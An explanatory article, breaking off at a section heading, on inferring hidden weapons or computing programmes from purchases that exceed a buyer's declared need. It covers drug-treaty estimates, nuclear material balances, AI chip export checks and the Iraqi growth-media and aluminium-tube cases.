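# Purchases beyond declared need as evidence of hidden military or computing programmes

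## What is a purchase beyond declared need, and how is it measured?

A purchase beyond declared need is one larger than the buyer's stated purpose requires. Weapons inspectors, export-control officials and drug regulators all look for such purchases because the extra goods may be going to an undisclosed weapons programme or armed force. A newer concern is that they may be going to an undisclosed large computing project.

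Suppose a farmer grows wheat on 50 hectares and the crop takes 200 kilograms of ammonium nitrate per hectare each year. The farm needs 10 tonnes, but the farmer buys 60. Ammonium nitrate is a dual-use item, a good with both civilian and military uses, because it can fertilise wheat or go into explosives. An official who looks at the sale knows only how much the farm needs, how much the farmer bought, and that the difference is 50 tonnes.

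If a buyer acquires more than the stated purpose requires, something must explain the difference. It is less certain that the explanation is a hidden programme. The farmer may have bought six years' supply ahead of a price rise, or may be buying for five neighbours as well, or a clerk may have typed 60 for 10. UN inspectors reasoned in this way about the nutrient that Iraq imported for growing bacteria, and a weapons programme did turn out to be the explanation, but the calculated excess would have been the same if the cause had been something else.

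The declared need is the quantity that a buyer's stated purpose would require over a stated period. It follows from the purpose, not from the size of the order, so a farmer who writes "60 tonnes, for 50 hectares of wheat" on the form has a declared need of 10 tonnes, the amount that area requires. The surplus is the quantity acquired above the declared need, here 50 tonnes. The excess ratio is the quantity acquired divided by the declared need for the same period, here 6. The ratio depends on the period chosen, since six years' supply bought at once gives a ratio of 6 over one year and 1 over six years.

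### A treaty built on the comparison

International drug control has run on this comparison for decades. Under the United Nations' *Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs, 1961* (1961), every state sends the International Narcotics Control Board (INCB), a panel of thirteen members, a yearly estimate for each drug. The estimate covers how much the country will consume for medicine and science, how much its factories will turn into other products, and how much it means to hold in stock on 31 December. The state also has to tell the Board what method it used. What the country then manufactures and imports during the year may not exceed this sum:

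> medical and scientific consumption + use in making other products + exports + additions to stock, up to the estimated level + purchases for "special" government purposes

If the Board finds that a country has an excess at the end of the year, the country must make or import that much less the next year. If exporters have shipped a country more than its estimates allow, the Board may notify other governments, which must stop authorising exports of that drug to the country for the rest of the year. Those governments may make an exception if the country files a supplementary estimate, or if the treatment of the sick depends on the shipment. National officials apply a similar check to the chemicals from which traffickers make amphetamines. *Legitimate needs for chemicals*, a guidance page from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), directs them to look up the importing country's declared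 annual requirement before authorising an export.

The deduction applies whatever the reason for the surplus. This is sensible because a surplus can have many innocent causes, and a deduction from next year's imports is a mild penalty for a clerical error. But the estimates are less reliable than they look. A government can file a supplementary estimate to cover drugs it has already over-imported, so the declared need can rise after the purchase to match it. The Board also has no power to question the figures for special government purposes, the category an undeclared government programme would fall under.

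### Surplus, missing goods, build-up and diversion

Suppose an inspector visits the farm in December and finds that the farmer has spread 10 tonnes on the fields and has 50 tonnes in the barn. The surplus is 50 tonnes and nothing is missing. A second farmer with the same land bought exactly 10 tonnes, spread 6, and has an empty barn. He has no surplus, but 4 tonnes are missing. Those 4 tonnes are an unaccounted-for quantity, which is the amount the buyer acquired minus the amount that has been explained.

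A surplus and an unaccounted-for quantity call for different questions and different evidence, though they are easy to confuse because both are measured in tonnes. For a surplus, the inspector asks why the buyer wanted so much, and the buyer's reason may be false and is hard to check. For an unaccounted-for quantity, the inspector asks where the goods went, and the answer is a place, a receipt or an accident report. To establish a surplus, someone has to judge how much the purpose requires, whereas counts and records are enough to establish an unaccounted-for quantity, even for an inspector who doesn't know how much fertiliser wheat needs.

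An open arms build-up differs from both findings. If a state announces that it will double its army and buys enough rifles to do so, its excess ratio is about 1. Its neighbours may have good reason to be afraid, but the purchase fits the stated purpose and leaves no gap that would suggest a hidden programme.

Diversion is the transfer of goods to a user or use other than the one declared. If the first farmer promised the supplier that the fertiliser was for his own wheat and then sold 10 tonnes to a quarry, he diverted them, even if he kept the receipt and an inspector can see them at the quarry. Diversion can also happen without any surplus. The second farmer may have ordered the right amount, diverted some of it and under-fertilised his fields. Anyone who checked only excess ratios would miss him. This would be a false negative (a hidden programme that raises no alarm).

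Location is even weaker evidence of use for AI chips, because a chip can switch tasks without being moved. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, therefore separates checks on where chips are, who has access to them, and what they compute. A chip in its approved location passes the first kind of check regardless of what it computes.

### Four ways to put a number on need

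The accuracy of an excess ratio depends on its denominator, which analysts estimate in four main ways: from past consumption, headcount, physical capacity, or comparison with similar buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, includes counterparts to all four in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a list of warning signs for companies that sell AI chips.

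An analyst can estimate a buyer's need this year from its past consumption, by taking what it used in earlier years and allowing for growth. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses a similar comparison when it tells sellers to be wary of a customer whose chip imports rose significantly after October 2022, when the United States first restricted such exports. The method takes little effort and needs no technical knowledge, but it doesn't work for a new buyer, which has no past consumption to compare. BIS also lists having received no advanced chips before October 2022 as a warning sign, but this is true of every honest customer founded since then.

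A worse problem is that past use may have been the wrong amount. INCB's *Guide on Estimating Requirements for Substances under International Control* (2012) came about because many governments could not say what their countries needed, and some could supply no estimate at all. At the time, 80 percent of the world's population had little or no access to controlled pain medicines, while some rich countries consumed too much of certain substances. A poor country's past consumption of morphine therefore reflects a shortage of the drug. If its health ministry begins to treat cancer pain properly, imports will rise to several times the historical level, and a test based only on past use will wrongly flag the increase. Such a test can also miss a hidden programme that has drawn on the same imports for ten years, because the baseline already includes what the programme uses.

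The recorded figure may not be consumption in the ordinary sense, because the drug treaty counts a drug as consumed once a wholesaler has supplied it to a pharmacy, hospital or laboratory. According to training material reproduced by the UK government, when pharmacies and hospitals import directly, the whole quantity counts as consumed in the year it enters the country. Some of it may still be on the shelf or may have gone elsewhere.

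The **headcount** method multiplies the number of authorised users by an allowance for each, and is the natural method for small arms. If a police force has 10,000 armed officers and the planning figure is 1.2 pistols per officer, to cover repairs and training, the force needs 12,000 pistols. An order that brings its holdings to 20,000 gives a ratio of holdings to need of about 1.7. BIS applies the same idea to a single buyer when it warns sellers about a customer with only a home address who orders more chips than one person could use.

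Both inputs can be disputed. The buyer usually supplies the headcount, and a government that wants more pistols can report more policemen. The allowance per officer is a convention, and at 2 pistols each, the same holdings of 20,000 would exactly match the need. Because weapons last for decades, an analyst can learn very little from one year's purchases and has to compare the number of users with the entire stock, including weapons the force bought in the 1990s and may or may not have scrapped.

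Some goods work only in a particular kind of plant, so the plant's physical capacity limits how many of them a buyer can use. AI chips need power, cooling and floor space, and BIS treats it as a warning sign when a data centre cannot confirm that it has enough of each for the chips on order.

The calculation is simple enough to do in full. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has a power rating of 700 watts, as MUFG's *Chart of the Day* (2026), a bank's research note, records. The rest of the server and the network draw power as well. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on computing, multiplies the chip's rating by 1.82 to cover them, and then by the ratio of the building's total power to the power of its computing equipment, which brings in cooling. With that last ratio at 1.1, a figure for an efficient modern site, the result is 700 × 1.82 × 1.1, or about 1,400 watts. So each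 chip takes 1.4 kilowatts with cooling included, and

> 20 megawatts ÷ 1.4 kilowatts per chip ≈ 14,000 chips.

If the owner of a 20-megawatt site orders 20,000 chips for it, the site can run at most 14,000 of them at full power at once. The excess ratio is therefore 1.4.

The figure of 14,000 chips depends on the assumed overhead. In a different calculation, Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to estimate the power needed for the whole facility. That gives 1.75 kilowatts per chip, so the site could hold about 11,400. MUFG's breakdown of data-centre power attributes 30 to 35 percent to cooling alone. A site like that would need roughly 2 kilowatts per chip and hold about 10,000. The order for 20,000 therefore has an excess ratio of 1.4, 1.75 or 2, depending on the overhead used. The ratio also depends on the chip. The A100, an earlier Nvidia model, is rated at 400 watts. With the first set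 of overheads, the site could hold about 25,000 of them, so an order for 20,000 would not exceed its capacity.

An outsider may have to estimate the megawatts too. Epoch AI does this from satellite images by identifying the type of cooling equipment and counting the units and their fans.

Even with perfect figures, capacity is only an upper limit on what a site can run, and the stated purpose may need far less. A company that says it will run a customer-service chatbot on 500 chips, and owns a building that could hold 14,000, can buy 10,000 and still pass the capacity test. The test can also make a legitimate purchase look excessive, as when a company orders chips for a second hall that it has not finished. Capacity is still probably the best of the four methods for this purpose, because chips need power and cooling, and power lines and cooling towers are hard to fake. BIS advises exporters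 to give extra scrutiny to data centres of 10 megawatts and above, which at 1.4 kilowatts per chip means about 7,000 chips. That threshold identifies sites that need closer attention but does not indicate a surplus, since a 10-megawatt site with 7,000 chips has an excess ratio of 1.

One way to identify a purchase beyond declared need is to compare the buyer with others of about the same size in the same business. BIS does this loosely when it warns sellers about logistics firms and mail centres named as recipients of large chip orders, because such firms do not normally need them. Avellar suggests that exporters compare a customer's declared use with corporate records and other public evidence of its line of business. This works well in obvious cases, such as a freight forwarder with 3,000 AI chips.

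In less clear-cut cases, the result depends on which peers are chosen for comparison. According to the INCB, Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and several European countries together consumed 90 percent of the world's pain medicines. A middle-income country's morphine imports look far too low beside that group's, but may look suspiciously high beside its neighbours'. An INCB statement attributes the disparity to countries' failure to estimate their medical requirements accurately. If so, the neighbours' figures are no guide to need. Similarly, if every company in an industry is hoarding chips, comparing them won't reveal the hoarding. The buyers that matter most to an inspector, such as a national laboratory or the largest data-centre company in a country, also tend to have no peers.

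Because each method fails for different reasons, a careful analyst will use at least two and report the excess ratio as a range. A ratio of 6 would still show an excess after substantial changes to the denominator, but assuming a different chip can eliminate the excess at a ratio of 1.4, as the data-centre example shows.

### Testing for missing goods

An unaccounted-for quantity needs no estimate of need. It comes from a material balance, a comparison of what a buyer acquired with what it used, lost, passed on or still has:

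> opening stock + acquisitions − recorded use, losses and transfers − closing stock = unaccounted-for quantity

Nuclear inspectors have long used this equation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to confirm that no one has diverted their uranium or plutonium to weapons. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) calls the result "material unaccounted for" and distinguishes two situations. Where a plant handles separate items, such as sealed fuel assemblies, the result should be zero, and any other number points to a problem such as a bookkeeping mistake. Where a plant handles powder, liquid or gas, the result is almost never zero, because every weighing and chemical analysis is slightly off.

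The IAEA therefore needs a way to tell a loss from measurement error. Its statisticians estimate the uncertainty in each of the four terms and combine these into one standard error for the whole balance. If the errors are independent, the standard error is the square root of the sum of the squared uncertainties. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF*, the documentation for a US safeguards software tool, sets out the derivation term by term. The inspectors then ask how surprising the observed quantity would be if nothing were missing. They draw a band around zero, usually two or three standard errors wide on each side. If the quantity falls outside the band, it is statistically significant and they investigate. Otherwise, it gives them no reason to suspect a loss.

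The width of the band sets the false-alarm rate. With a band of two standard errors, about 4.6 percent of balances will fall outside by chance when nothing is missing; with three, about 0.3 percent will. The IAEA chooses the rate before it looks at the data and keeps it small (its example is 1 percent) to limit the false alarms inspectors must investigate. A lower rate requires a wider band, which makes real losses harder to detect. The uncertainty the IAEA expects when a plant closes its balance ranges from 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment to 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing, and is 25 percent for a separate waste store. At 1 percent, a plant that handles 1,000 kilograms of plutonium has a standard error of 10 kilograms. With a band of two standard errors, a theft of 15 kilograms would more likely than not go undetected. The IAEA uses the term "diversion into MUF" for a theft in which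 the thief doesn't falsify the records and relies on measurement uncertainty to hide the loss.

Sandia National Laboratories report a result by the statisticians Avenhaus and Jaech that checking more often does not improve the chance of detecting a slow leak over a fixed period. At a fixed false-alarm rate, a single balance over the entire period detects the leak at least as well as any series of shorter ones. Shorter balances do help inspectors find out when and where the loss occurred.

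Now the same test on chips. A company bought 50,000 AI chips and had none before. Inspectors see 30,000 in use and 8,000 in storage, and the company has papers to show that it resold 4,000. Chips, unlike fertiliser, are still there after use, so the chips in use belong to the closing stock:

> 0 + 50,000 − 4,000 − (30,000 + 8,000) = 8,000 chips unaccounted for

If the declared purpose needed only the 30,000 chips in use, the surplus is 20,000 and the excess ratio is about 1.7. Of the surplus chips, 12,000 are in a warehouse or with a known buyer, so only 8,000 are missing.

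Whether a discrepancy of 8,000 chips raises an alarm depends on its standard error and on the threshold chosen before the inspection. Suppose the standard error is 3,000, which puts the discrepancy 2.7 standard errors from zero. That exceeds a threshold of two standard errors, and also the threshold of about 2.6 that gives a two-sided false-alarm rate of 1 percent, but it falls short of a threshold of three. If 8,000 chips really are missing, a threshold of two will detect the loss about three times in four, and a threshold of three little more than one time in three.

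Chips are separate items, so by the IAEA's logic a full count of them should have an error of zero. A standard error of 3,000 means the inspectors have not counted them all. They may have opened a sample of racks, or estimated the number from the site's electricity use. If the standard error is 9 percent (2,700 chips) for chips in use and about 16 percent (1,300) for chips in storage, the two combine to roughly 3,000. Counting every chip in storage would reduce that only to 2,700. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the machine halls, so an extra day of inspection should be spent there.

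The test can mistake a clerical error for a loss, and more precise measurement does not fix this. The IAEA's error estimates cover the measuring process but not mistakes such as a wrongly copied figure. Suppose the purchase ledger counts one shipment of 8,000 chips twice, once when it left the manufacturer and once when a distributor passed it on. The company bought only 42,000 chips and all of them are where they should be, but the balance still comes to 8,000, or 2.7 standard errors. If better inspection halves the standard error to 1,500, the same mistake comes to 5.3 standard errors and looks like near-certain proof of a loss.

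Deliberate errors can also hide an excess. If the company forges invoices to raise its resales from 4,000 to 12,000, the unaccounted-for quantity drops to zero and the test detects nothing. The IAEA faces the same problem at nuclear plants, where an operator can adjust unverified entries for waste or losses until the balance closes. Falsifying records is more tempting for goods that are used up, since nobody can go back and count fertiliser that a farmer says he spread last spring. Inspectors therefore check the entries against something the buyer does not control. They measure a sample themselves and compare it with the operator's figure, or compare the amount the shipper reports sending with the amount the receiver reports getting. For the chip company, they would call the supposed buyer of the 12,000.

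A material balance cannot detect purchases that never entered the ledger. If a front company bought another 20,000 chips under a different name, the recorded figures could still balance perfectly. For compute, the processing capacity of AI chips, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that ruling out undeclared use requires verifiers both to account for the use of the data centres they know about and to establish that no one has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. The material balance is a tool for the first task.

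A real surplus or shortfall is a possible indicator, meaning an observable fact that is more likely if a hidden programme exists than if it does not. How much weight it deserves depends on two more numbers. The base rate is the share of all monitored buyers who run a hidden programme. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the indicator is with a hidden programme than without one. The inspectors' 1 percent is a different number, the chance that measurement error alone will set off the alarm. A real loss, such as the theft of 8,000 chips from a company's warehouse, would also set it off without any hidden programme.

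## How did import records expose Iraq's biological weapons programme?

Laboratories developing vaccines and laboratories developing weapons might both keep anthrax bacteria. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 separates the two partly by amount. Its first article forbids states to produce, stockpile or acquire biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 similarly treats toxic chemicals as weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A state with a peaceful use for a few grams therefore can't use it to justify a tonne. Neither clause gives a number, so someone has to work out how much a peaceful purpose requires.

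Iraq signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but ratified it only in June 1991, according to UNMOVIC's *Compendium*, a history of the Iraqi programme by a later UN inspectorate. By then, the Gulf War had ended and the UN Security Council had imposed a stricter rule, ordering Iraq to give up all its biological weapons and agents, and the plants that made them. The Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to check that Iraq complied. Iraq told UNSCOM that it had never had biological weapons. It admitted only to a small military research project, which had ten staff and had produced ten papers.

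A purchase of growth media, which neither convention names, discredited this account. Growth media are nutrients for culturing bacteria, typically powders made from digested yeast, milk or meat. Hospitals use small amounts to identify the germ infecting a patient. A weapons plant dissolves them in water and feeds them to bacteria in a fermenter, a temperature-controlled tank also used by breweries and vaccine factories.

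### The hospital explanation

In 1988 an Iraqi purchasing office, the Technical and Scientific Materials Import Division (TSMID), imported nearly 39,000 kilograms of growth media. Iraq said the office had bought them for the Ministry of Health, for use in hospital laboratories. But Iraq also declared that all its hospitals together used less than 200 kilograms a year. UNSCOM compared the two figures in its April 1995 report to the Security Council (United Nations, 1995). At that rate, the imports would have lasted the hospitals about 195 years, although the manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four to five years.

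Over one year, the excess ratio is about 195. A hospital system might reasonably buy ahead for the five-year shelf life, but the declared need for that period is 1,000 kilograms, which still leaves a ratio of 39. UNSCOM complained that Iraq's consumption figures were imprecise and kept changing, but this makes little difference, because the hospitals would have had to use 39 times what Iraq declared to finish the shipment before the guarantee ran out.

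Iraq replied that the order had been a one-time mistake. The ratio alone can't rule that out, and UNSCOM based its case against a mistake on other features of the purchases.

The growth media came in packaging unsuited to hospitals. Media spoil quickly once opened, so suppliers normally sell them to diagnostic laboratories in packs of 0.1 to 1 kilogram. TSMID's imports came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, and one 100-kilogram drum could supply all of Iraq's hospitals for half a year. The packaging is probably weaker evidence than it looks, because an order of 39 tonnes, whether mistaken or deliberate, is likely to be delivered in drums.

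The types of growth media TSMID bought are harder to explain as hospital supplies. It bought only a few of the media that hospitals need and left out the ones they used most. The media it bought were suitable for growing anthrax and the bacterium that makes botulinum toxin, both of which Iraq's declared research project had studied.

The Ministry of Health's own purchases were even stronger evidence, because it kept buying media in small packs through its own import office, including a few kilograms of two types that TSMID had bought by the tonne only months earlier. The ministry would probably have had little reason to do this if the drums were its own. UNSCOM also learned of further purchases in 1989 and 1990 and found more large packages in Iraq, which made it much harder to believe that the 1988 order was a one-off mistake.

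A material balance showed that about 22 tonnes of the growth media were still in storage and 17 tonnes were missing. Iraq said that it had sent the 17 tonnes to hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed all of it in 1991, along with the paperwork. If so, none of it had gone to regions that escaped the riots, such as Baghdad. Iraq also had not tried to resupply the hospitals that lost their stock, although it had tonnes of the same product in good condition. It produced documents for some of the deliveries, but later admitted that it had "recreated" them.

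TSMID's other purchases also suggested a biological weapons programme. In 1989 it bought four container-filling machines and a spray dryer that could turn bacterial slurry into particles of 1 to 10 micrometres, a size suited to spreading an agent through the air. It had also tried to order virulent strains of anthrax. Iraq denied this, but the supplier it approached confirmed it.

Iraq described its Al Hakam plant as a factory for single-cell protein, an animal feed made from microbes. The original design included fine filters for the air entering and leaving the animal house, an expensive precaution for a plant that was not supposed to handle anything infectious. Iraq said the filters were there to stop the spread of animal diseases. It had built the plant in great secrecy and could not produce any public announcement of it, although it now called the plant one of the largest of its kind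 in the world. Iraq had also falsified the end-user certificate for one of the plant's fermenters. The certificate, which identifies the user of the goods to the exporter, named a different site and a different organisation.

Inspectors could visit Al Hakam and still misjudge its purpose. CBW Events, a chronology of chemical and biological warfare, cites a former UNSCOM official's account of a 1994 internal report in which inspectors concluded that the site could not be used to produce biological weapons. This conclusion infuriated some of their colleagues. A fermenter looks much the same whether it is used for civilian or weapons production, so inspectors needed evidence from outside the site.

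### From suspicion to admission

In autumn 1994, UNSCOM reviewed everything it had learned from inspections, talks with Iraq and friendly governments, and tried to draw up a material balance for equipment and growth media. The review strengthened an existing suspicion of Al Hakam, and inspectors followed up by interviewing more than 50 Iraqis. *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, a compilation of UNSCOM reports by the Federation of American Scientists, describes these events.

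In December UNSCOM wrote to several governments to ask what their companies had sold to Iraq. According to JTA, a Jewish news agency relaying a *New York Times* investigation, Israel supplied copies of records showing that Oxoid, a British company, had sold Iraq 10 tons of growth media. JTA also reported that without these documents the inspectors might have had to clear Iraq. That claim is hard to test, and JTA attributes the account of Israel's help to unnamed intelligence experts. Still, sales records had an advantage over anything Iraq could provide, because Iraq could not alter a supplier's records.

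UNSCOM put its findings to Iraq in February 1995, and Iraq denied everything. At the end of the month, UNSCOM's head, Rolf Ekeus, described the imports to UN officials at a closed meeting. "This can only coincide with the production of biological weapons," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iraq Concealing Biological Arms Effort, U.N. Says*. UNSCOM was more careful in April, telling the Security Council that there was a "high risk" that Iraq had bought the materials for weapons and used some of them. The April wording was better because the imports and false explanations made a weapons programme very likely, but nobody had yet shown that the missing 17 tonnes had gone into a fermenter.

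In March 1995 Iraq submitted a new "full, final and complete" declaration, which repeated the denial. UNSCOM thought it so far from the evidence that there was no point in checking it. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and had produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam, but it still denied having put any agent into a weapon. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995), published that October, Iraq then drafted a declaration with new figures for the agents it had made and the media it had used up. Iraq knew by then that it had to account for the missing media, and the inspectors strongly suspected that it had chosen the figures to do so.

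The weapons themselves came to light after General Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and for years the head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan on 7 August. Ten days later Iraq withdrew the declaration it had submitted at the start of the month and admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. On 20 August UNSCOM obtained a large cache of documents. Iraq now declared that it had produced at least 19,000 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin and 8,500 litres of concentrated anthrax.

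### What the quantity contributed

Published figures for the imports range from 33 to 43 tonnes, mainly because they cover different purchases. The 39 tonnes are what TSMID bought in 1988 alone. Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, a former UNSCOM inspector, gives 42 tonnes for everything imported before 1991, according to a summary of her paper in The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*. UNSCOM's successor, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), had documents for about 43 tonnes. Both totals include purchases made after 1988. With 22 tonnes found in storage, the amount missing is 20 tonnes on Kraatz-Wadsack's total, rather than 17.

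The 33 tons reported by the Los Angeles Times are harder to reconcile with the other figures, because they were supposed to cover 1988 and 1989 but are less than the later figure for 1988 alone. Ekeus was speaking six weeks before the April report, so the count was probably incomplete. The argument holds whichever total is used, since even 33 tonnes would have lasted the hospitals 165 years.

The quantity of the imports mattered most at the start. It showed that hospital demand could not account for them, which forced Iraq to claim instead that they were a mistake. UNSCOM could check that claim against the types of nutrient imported, the later orders and the ministry's own purchases. The case needed both these checks and the quantity, which is what everyone remembers. An enormous surplus alone could still have been a mistake, and without it UNSCOM would have had only some oddly chosen nutrients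 and a feed factory with expensive filters.

The amount of growth media Iraq imported was a poor guide to the size of the programme. More than half of the 1988 shipment was still in storage, and Iraq later declared that it had used about 13 tonnes of the four main media to make agents. If that figure is roughly right, an analyst who assumed that all 39 tonnes had been used to make agents would have overestimated production about threefold. The imports also could not show whether Iraq had filled any bombs with agents. Iraq's July admission conceded about as much as the growth media had shown, since it acknowledged producing agents but denied making weapons.

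The growth media had made Iraq's denial untenable, but Iraq timed its admission with the Security Council's sanctions in mind. In May 1995 the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, had told UNSCOM that Iraq would address the biological question in late June if it saw good prospects of relief.

The surplus also gave very late warning. TSMID placed its big orders in 1988, and Iraq had deployed biological bombs and warheads by January 1991. UNSCOM compared the imports with hospital demand only in the winter of 1994–95, when it had inspectors in the country and legal powers that no export official has. The suppliers had always known how much growth media they were shipping. If any supplier or licensing office asked in 1988 how much a country's hospitals need, the question led to no action.

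### The missing remainder

After 1995 Iraq no longer denied why it had bought the growth media, and the dispute shifted to where it had all gone. UNSCOM gave its last full accounting in a January 1999 report, circulated as the United Nations' *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999). The first four columns of figures below are Iraq's declarations for the four main media. The last column is UNSCOM's estimate of the minimum amount unaccounted for. All figures are in kilograms.

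| Medium | Acquired | Used for agents | Lost or wasted | Left in 1991 | Unaccounted for, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casein | 17,554 | 7,074 | 145 | 10,335 | 460 |
| Thioglycollate broth | 6,036 | 4,130 | 58 | 1,848 | 80 |
| Yeast extract | 7,070 | 1,964 | 15 | 5,090 | 520 |
| Peptone | 1,500 | 45 | 705 | 750 | 1,100 |

Three of Iraq's four balances close to the kilogram and the fourth is out by one, which is far too exact. Even at nuclear plants, a balance for powders almost never comes to zero. Iraq had estimated the media used from its estimate of how much agent it had made. UNSCOM concluded that the reported loss of 705 kilograms of peptone was just the figure needed to make the sum balance. Iraq said that thieves had taken most of the missing peptone from a school where Al Hakam's staff had stored equipment during the war, but UNSCOM had reason to believe that nobody had ever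 kept media there.

UNSCOM made its own estimate by starting with the known imports and subtracting the amounts that Iraq said it had used or lost and the amounts that inspectors had seen destroyed in 1996. It did not subtract the peptone that Iraq claimed was stolen. The four remainders total 2,160 kilograms, or about 5 percent of the imports. UNSCOM calculated that the missing yeast extract was enough to produce 26,000 litres of anthrax, more than three times what Iraq had declared.

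That conversion uses 20 grams of yeast extract per litre, so a single mislabelled 25-kilogram drum holds enough for 1,250 litres of anthrax. Iraq had opened most of the containers of yeast extract and peptone before the inspectors destroyed them, and some had wrong or duplicate labels. Depending on how the inspectors read the labels, they had destroyed between 200 and 470 kilograms of peptone. UNSCOM said it did not know what had happened to the missing media. It thought the true amount of yeast extract unaccounted for was probably much higher than 520 kilograms, but it did not claim to have found a stock of anthrax.

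In the months before the 2003 invasion, this distinction largely disappeared. The CIA's October 2002 paper *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* stated that Iraq had "invested more heavily in biological weapons" since inspections ended in 1998. In January 2003 President George W. Bush told Congress that, according to the United Nations, Saddam Hussein had had the means to produce over 25,000 litres of anthrax and had not accounted for it. The figure appears to go back to UNSCOM's calculation for yeast extract, but in a speech that made the case for war it sounded like a count of existing stocks. The error had other sources too. American intelligence relied on an informant's false account of mobile laboratories, and officials cited Iraq's purchases of aluminium tubes as evidence of a nuclear programme.

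The inspectors' own assessment had meanwhile become less alarming, at least for growth media. In UNMOVIC's *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), a working document dated two weeks before the invasion, the total amount of media accounted for came within a few percent of known imports. UNMOVIC still considered that Iraq had not adequately accounted for peptone and another medium, tryptone soya broth. But it noted that inspectors had supervised the destruction of about 1,400 kilograms of media that nobody could identify, more than the entire peptone shortfall UNSCOM had estimated.

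UNMOVIC decided that more questions to Iraq were unlikely to make the yeast extract figures more precise, but it did not clear Iraq of making more anthrax than it had declared. It calculated from the number of fermenters available that Iraq could have made another 7,000 litres. This would have taken only 140 kilograms of yeast extract, less than the uncertainty in the accounts, so the accounts could neither confirm nor rule out the extra production.

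After the invasion, the US-led Iraq Survey Group (2004) searched the country and found no stocks of biological weapons. It did find that Iraq had worked on making its own growth media in the 1990s, and it suspected that the government meant to resume the weapons programme one day. But it had no direct evidence that anyone had used these media to grow anthrax after 1991.

The remainder could exist without a hidden stock because Iraq had secretly destroyed weapons and materials in the summer of 1991, with no inspectors present and few verifiable records. UNMOVIC describes the quantities destroyed then as one of UNSCOM's major problems. If Iraq had burned 500 kilograms of media in a pit without weighing them, the balance would show 500 kilograms missing, just as it would if Iraq had hidden them. With so much undocumented destruction, inspectors should have expected a remainder whether or not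 Iraq was hiding anything, so its likelihood ratio was close to 1. The 1988 surplus was stronger evidence of a hidden programme, because a country buying only for its hospitals would almost never have bought 39 tonnes.

Inspectors had good reason not to take Iraq's word about the pit. In 1992 Iraq declared that it had destroyed 89 missiles, when it had destroyed 83. According to the October 1995 United Nations report, it added the other six to conceal that it was making its own missile engines. A government that has padded its destruction figures once may do so again, which is a reason to leave the accounts open but not evidence of what is in the bunker.

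The inspection rules made the misreading easier. The Security Council had put the burden of proof on Iraq, which had to disclose everything so that UNSCOM could verify it. In August 1998 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM either prove Iraq still had banned items or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM rightly refused, since Iraq controlled most of the evidence. Under this system, "unaccounted for" meant that Iraq had not proved its case. A government deciding whether to go to war needs to know whether the weapons exist, and missing records are very weak evidence that they do.

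The 2,160 kilograms of missing growth media, if Iraq still had them, would have been well past their guarantee date. The manufacturers thought the media might still be usable if kept dry, but Iraq would also have needed live cultures, working fermenters and munitions to turn them into weapons. The missing quantity is therefore more useful as an upper limit on undeclared production than as a count of hidden stock. UNMOVIC used it that way for botulinum toxin. Iraq's fermenters could have produced about 7,000 litres more toxin than it had declared, but too little of the right media was missing to make that likely.

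## What did purchases of aluminium tubes show in Iraq and in North Korea?

In March 2001, more than two years after UN inspectors had left Iraq, American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 tubes of 7075-T6, a high-strength aluminium alloy. North Korea was buying thousands of aluminium tubes at about the same time. The CIA inferred, partly from the size of the orders, that each country was building a large plant to enrich uranium for bombs. Iraq turned out to have had no enrichment programme since 1991. North Korea did have one, and in November 2010 it showed American visitors an enrichment plant, though probably not the one the CIA had described.

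A gas centrifuge spins a gas containing uranium at very high speed to separate out the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs use. The spinning part has to withstand great stress, so a strong tube might be used for it. Each machine enriches so little that a weapons programme needs thousands of them.

### An order for 60,000 tubes

David Albright, who had worked with the IAEA's inspectors in Iraq in the 1990s, traced the order after the war. According to *Iraq's Aluminum Tubes* (Albright 2003), Iraq's military procurement organisation gave a Baghdad trader $900,000 in 2000 to buy 60,000 tubes at $15 each. The trader went to a company in Jordan, which found an Australian dealer, who placed the order with a factory in China. The factory shipped about 2,000 tubes in May 2001, and the Jordanian government seized them on arrival. A second Iraqi company then took over the order, which was reduced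 to 54,000 tubes because the price had risen. It also received another order for 60,000, bringing the total to 114,000.

Iraq never received any of these tubes. An analyst who measures attempted purchases can easily count the same need twice, because a buyer who fails with one supplier will ask others. Adding the first order to the later total gives 174,000 tubes, but 54,000 of those are the same tubes ordered again. The second company's partners looked for suppliers in Austria, France, Italy, Germany and Turkey, and the IAEA later found five versions of a single order in Iraqi records.

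The buyers also lied about what the tubes were for. When the Australian dealer asked, the Jordanian company told him that the tubes would be made into flanges and pulleys for cars, and a letter from a Canadian firm supported this claim. Albright later telephoned the man who had signed the letter, and under questioning he admitted that he owned the Jordanian company.

A false stated end use had helped to expose Iraq's biological programme, but it did little to show what the aluminium tubes were for. UN resolutions barred Iraq from importing tubes this strong for any purpose without UN approval and monitoring, so Iraq had a reason to lie whether it wanted them for rockets or for centrifuges.

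### One number read both ways

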